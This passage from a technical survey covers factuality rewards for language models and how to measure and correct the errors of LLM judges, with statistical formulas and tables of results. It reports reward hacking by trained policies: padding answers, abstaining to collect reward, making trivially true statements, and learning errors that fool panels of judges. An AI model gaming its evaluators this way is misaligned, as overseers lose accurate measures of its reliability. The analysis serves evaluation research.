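R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. The researchers varied the weights λ and μ while training Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, a preference rate below 50% means GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers.

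| Parts of the reward | Claims supported by search | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o prefers the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the highest factual accuracy gave the worst answers, because it padded them with true but less relevant statements. Adding the relevance judge lowered accuracy by a few points but made the answers better than the original's. The researchers note that no human checked the results, and that a policy trained on one verification system may adapt to its quirks. They tried to limit this by using different models for training and for the final evaluation.

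Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A judge compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on this reward, on VeriScore, and on a language model's rating of an answer's overall quality, and compared the results.

| Reward | False claims in biographies | Wrong answers to trivia questions | Win rate in a test of chat quality |
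|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 71.2% | 54.7% |
| Rating of overall quality | 80.4% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| No contradiction | 45.8% | 26.8% | 53.9% |

The quality rating is the closest to closed-book grading, though it wasn't specifically about facts. Training on it made the biographies slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1 out of 10.

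An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims has a 77% chance of containing no error, and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. The policy did shorten its biographies, from an average of 30 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong. When the penalty for diverging from the original model was too weak, the policy learned to write brief answers with very little information. The policy exploited a different loophole in VeriScore by making general statements that were trivially true.

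The reward also gives full marks to "I don't know", and the trained model said this on 55% of the trivia questions. When it had to answer anyway, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training. So even with a reward based on search, the model learned when to say it didn't know rather than learning the answers.

The rule also gives full marks to an invented detail that no retrieved page mentions, because nothing contradicts it. The final test of the biographies was stricter and required the documents to support each claim, and the trained model did much better on that too. *FARCA* (2026) addresses verifiers that don't really rely on their evidence. It estimates how much each verdict depends on the key sentences in the evidence and gives less weight to verdicts that depend on them less.

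Speed remains the main argument for rewards without search. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computed a factuality reward with no searches during training in 57 seconds, compared with 198 for FActScore and 235 for VeriScore when each ran its steps one after another. Building the checklists and training the reward models first took 20 hours. The speed advantage may matter less than it seems, because Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut VeriScore's time from two minutes to under five seconds per answer by running its steps in parallel on a large cluster.

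### Errors that every judge shares

Zhou found that requiring several judges to agree did not stop a policy from learning to fool them. Zhou rewarded answers only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted them. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The policy had learned to make errors that models in general tend to accept, since Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

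Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why averaging can't prevent this. In a simple version of their model, judge j gives an answer the score q + c + uⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is the judge's own error. If the errors are independent of each other and there are J judges, then:

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

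Adding judges shrinks the contribution of u, the error specific to each judge, but not the error they all share. The shared error also limits a panel's number of effective votes. Disagreement among the judges depends only on u, so finding the shared error requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption.

Optimisation makes the shared error more harmful, because it searches for answers with a high score. Suppose a developer generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the average's error, and very large errors are rare enough, the expected overrating of the chosen answer is at most:

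√(2 × v × ln K)

If c and u each have a variance of 1, this limit for the best of 16 answers is 3.3 points with one judge and 2.6 with four, and adding more judges can't bring it below about 2.4. Choosing from 1,000 answers raises the four-judge limit to 4.2, which is worse than the 3.3 for one judge and 16 answers.

Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers that a very small model gave to each GSM8K problem. The panel overrated its choices less than a single judge did and picked a correct answer slightly more often, by 2.8 percentage points. But it picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although the 32 answers included a correct one for about 37%. None of the five alternatives to averaging the judges' scores, such as using the lowest score or giving some judges more weight, was clearly better at picking correct answers. These results concern selecting answers,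 and a small experiment with training was inconclusive.

They also derived a way to bound the judges' error using outside measures of quality. The bound was too loose to be informative with the 80 pairs of answers they had for this purpose, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

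## How much outside evidence makes the scores usable?

As long as nobody trains the policy on the judge's verdicts, a developer needs far fewer than the 100,000 checked pairs that Afrin and Shihab's bound would require. If people check a few hundred claims against outside sources, the developer can measure how often the judge errs and correct its scores.

### Correcting the accepted rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true claims that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. If θ is the share of claims that are true, then:

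accepted rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (accepted rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 accepts 800 of 1,000 claims. The corrected share of true claims is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. As a check, the judge would accept 691 of the 727 true claims and 109 of the 273 false ones, for a total of 800.

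This judge overrates any policy that is right less than 89% of the time and underrates any that is right more often. At 89%, the false claims it accepts and the true claims it rejects cancel out. The share of claims it accepts can also show that the formula doesn't fit. A judge with these error rates should accept between 40% and 95% of claims, whatever the policy's accuracy, so if it accepts 98%, the error rates must be wrong for those claims.

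### How precise the corrected rate is

People can check only a sample, so the two error rates are themselves uncertain. If the judge grades n claims, and the checked sample contains m₁ true and m₀ false ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[ A(1 − A)/n + θ² × S₁(1 − S₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × S₀(1 − S₀)/m₀ ] / (S₁ + S₀ − 1)²

A is the accepted rate, S₁ the sensitivity and S₀ the specificity. Suppose the judge in the example grades 10,000 claims and people check 200 of them at random, finding about 145 true and 55 false. The 95% margin of error is 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 81%. Having the judge grade more claims would hardly reduce this margin, because the first term contributes only 3% of the total.

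A developer who ignored the judge and counted the true claims among the 200 would have a margin of 6 points. The correction did worse because it used the checks only to measure the judge. The developer can get a smaller margin by combining the judge's verdicts with a direct count of true claims. Checking 160 of the claims that the judge accepted and 40 of those it rejected would show that about 86% of the accepted claims and 18% of the rejected ones are true. Weighting these figures by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 73% again, with a margin of 5 points. Without the judge, that precision would take 320 checks. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a more general method from 2023, can achieve a similar gain with a simple random sample.

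Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when their correction beats using the same human labels for a direct count. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of which answer people prefer.

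### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no better than the policy can at most halve the number of checks. Let ρ be the correlation between a claim's truth and the judge's verdict on it. No unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average over repeated samples, can make one check worth more than this many:

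1 / (1 − ρ²)

The theorem shows that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy's claims are. Each human check used with the judge's scores is therefore worth at most two checks without them, however many claims the judge grades. The theorem assumes that claims and verdicts are either right or wrong, that people check a random sample, and that the method has no other information about which claims are difficult.

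The proof uses calculus to search all possible combinations of error rates, but an example shows the idea. If 90 of 100 claims are true and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, the most informative judge possible rejects all 10 false claims and 10 true ones. The 80 accepted claims are certainly true, and each rejected claim is as likely to be true as false. The uncertainty about a claim, measured as variance, falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so one check with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 without them. If the policy and judge are both right 99% of the time, it is worth 1.98. False claims become rarer as the models improve, but the judge can still wrongly reject as many true claims as there are false ones.

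To estimate the accuracy of the 90% policy to within 2 percentage points, a developer would need about 860 checks without a judge and 480 with this one.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the policy can further reduce the number of outside checks needed. If it makes a fraction ε of the policy's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter as many errors could make one check worth up to eight. A closed-book judge might make fewer mistakes because models can recognise some facts that they can't recall. In practice, Dorner and colleagues found smaller gains. On MMLU, leading 2024 models used as judges made one check worth more than two only when they graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's probabilities helped a little.

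### Setting bounds on a bad judge

The limit applies only to unbiased methods, so a method that tolerates a little bias can do better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the policy's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, by finding the values that make all the data most probable. The data include the checked outputs and the judge's verdicts on many unchecked ones. The error rates must fall within a plausible range calculated from the checked sample. For example, if the judge rejected 33 of 55 false claims, its specificity would have to lie between about 0.52 and 0.67.

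The bounds help because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's error rates. According to the paper's formulas, if the developer knew the example judge's error rates exactly, the judge's verdicts on 10,000 further claims would make each of the 200 checks worth about 20 checks. When the developer has to estimate the error rates from the same 200 checks, each is worth only about 1.6.

The method therefore assumes that the bounds contain the true error rates. The bounds are 75% intervals by default, so they will sometimes miss. Suppose a developer fixes the specificity at 0.60 when it is really 0.50. The corrected rate is then 73% instead of 67%, and having the judge grade another million claims won't reduce the error. The method also assumes that the checked and unchecked outputs come from the same policy and that the judge treats them alike. The theorems cover error rates fixed at single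 values, not the ranges that the method uses in practice.

On tests involving toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what a developer would get from 10% more human labels. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, with separate bounds for each group, reduced it by up to about 30%, roughly equivalent to 43% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. Shen and colleagues did not test factual claims.

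### What the sample must match

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if a new batch contains more false claims than the checked sample did, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It fails if the new false claims are harder to detect. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true claims, and rejects 90% of false claims about capital cities but only 30% of those about footballers. A sample with equal numbers of false claims on each topic gives a specificity of 0.60. If the policy then writes only about footballers and is right half the time, the judge accepts 82.5% of its claims, and the corrected estimate of its accuracy is 77% instead of 50%.

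The difficulty and dates of the sampled claims also matter. If the sample contains crude errors, such as randomly altered numbers, the judge's specificity can look higher than it is on the plausible errors a policy makes. A sample about events before the judge's training doesn't measure how the judge handles later events, such as a change of chief executive last month. The simplest safeguard is to draw the sample at random from the claims the judge will grade.

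Training on a judge's verdicts changes which false claims a policy makes, so an old sample no longer measures the right error rates. The same problem arises when a developer compares two policies. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. For one judge, Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 means a verdict carries no information. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

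| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both policies | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI, with separate checks for each policy | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Gemma was the more accurate policy, but the uncorrected verdicts ranked it behind, and correcting both scores with one set of error rates widened the gap. Using separate error rates for each policy removed the false certainty but left uncertainty margins of around 50 points. PPI correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. Fiedler recommends that developers measure both error rates for every policy, report the uncertainty, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor.

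Replacing the judge requires less new human checking than replacing the policy. A developer can run a new judge on claims that people have already checked, but a new policy makes new claims, and people have to check a sample of them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) note that a choice of model or judge can go out of date within months, so they recommend a repeatable procedure over any particular judge.

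Renewing the sample gets harder as policies improve. Measuring a specificity of about 0.60 to within 10 points takes roughly 90 false claims. If only 5% of a policy's claims are false, finding 90 takes about 1,800 random checks. A developer can reduce this number by checking a larger share of the claims the judge rejected, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Accepting some verdicts and checking the rest

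A judge that is unreliable on average may still be reliable when it is confident. A developer can accept the confident verdicts and send the other claims to a search-based check or a person. The share of claims that the judge decides is its coverage, and lowering coverage should lower the error rate.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured this trade-off on five small open models that answered multiple-choice questions and then rated their own answers with P(True). When Qwen2.5 7B's answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, were ranked by P(True), 27.1% of the top 80% were wrong, compared with 36.9% when they were ranked by the average probability of the answer's tokens. Keeping errors to 10% or less left 46.3% of the answers with P(True) and only 0.9% with the token probabilities.

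P(True) was much less useful on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Its ROC-AUC for Qwen was 0.67, compared with 0.89 on ARC-Challenge. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B it was 0.49, no better than guessing. The total probability of the answer was often a better guide for these models. One would expect this if a model had learned the misconception as fact. A confidence threshold that works for one kind of claim may therefore fail for another, so a developer needs outside labels for each kind to test it.

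*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses such labels to set two thresholds. If the judge is confident enough without looking anything up, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web and asks the judge again. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system refers the claim to a person. The developer chooses a maximum error rate, and the system picks thresholds that keep a statistical upper bound on the error rate, calculated from the labelled claims, below that maximum.

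The size of the labelled sample limits how strict the maximum can be. Even if the judge makes no errors on m labelled claims, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

It takes 59 correct verdicts in a row to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Strictly, the guarantee covers only thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many threshold pairs on the same labels and keeping the best makes the result too optimistic, so Badshah and colleagues also report a more cautious version that allows for this.

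With a maximum error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B could judge about 45% of the answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without a search. But that limit is loose for most purposes.

Some simpler schemes skip the labels and accept a verdict whenever the judge is, say, 90% confident, expecting 10% of those verdicts to be wrong. That works only if the judge's confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that a confidence score learned from human labels stayed within the chosen error limit more often than the alternatives tested, including the judge's own output probabilities.

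Whether the scores are usable depends on the error rate of the whole system. If the judge decides 46 of 100 claims with 10% errors, and a search-based check decides the other 54 with 15% errors, the system makes about 13 mistakes. The developer has to measure the search-based check's error rate on claims the judge left undecided, because they are probably harder than average. For the same reason, the share of true claims among the judge's confident verdicts is not an estimate of the policy's accuracy.

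### When the outside source is wrong

Measuring a judge requires an outside source whose mistakes have different causes from the judge's. People who check claims make mistakes, and a parish register can contain the wrong date, but a clerk's error from 1810 didn't come from the judge's training data. A sceptic might add that every outside source needs its own check, which leads back to the problem of the criterion, but the source doesn't have to be certain to be used for this measurement.

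Suppose a judge's verdicts are right 80% of the time and the human labels are right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 77% of claims, so the judge looks slightly worse than it is. If the labels are wrong only on claims that the judge also gets wrong, the two agree on 85%, and the judge looks better than it is. The same label error rate can therefore lead a developer to trust the judge too little or too much, depending on how much the labels' errors overlap with the judge's.

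Independent errors are also easier to find than shared ones, which produce no disagreement between the labels and the judge. In the example, the two disagree on 23 of every 100 claims, and the label is wrong in 4 of those 23. Rechecking only the disagreements against a third source would correct four fifths of the label errors.

A developer can lose this independence without noticing. DeShong and colleagues propose that experts grade answers without seeing the judge's scores. Checkers who ask a chatbot can also introduce the judge's errors. Even human labels may not be accurate enough to count as the truth. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies equally to crowd workers whose majority vote is less accurate than the policy.

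Label errors do the most damage when a program optimises to match the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a model reviewing legal documents. Human reviewers supplied the labels, but the software that loaded them reversed some of the decisions, and the system deleted correct compliance rules to agree with a corrupted label. In a separate test of code quality, engineers scored only 15 of the 54 software directories, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this used a model as ground truth, which the paper argues against.

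Errors in the labels also limit how low an error rate a developer can demonstrate. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will appear to err on 2% of claims. Showing that a judge errs less than 1% of the time therefore takes more accurate labels as well as more of them. One way to make labels more accurate is to have two people check each claim separately and a third settle their disagreements.
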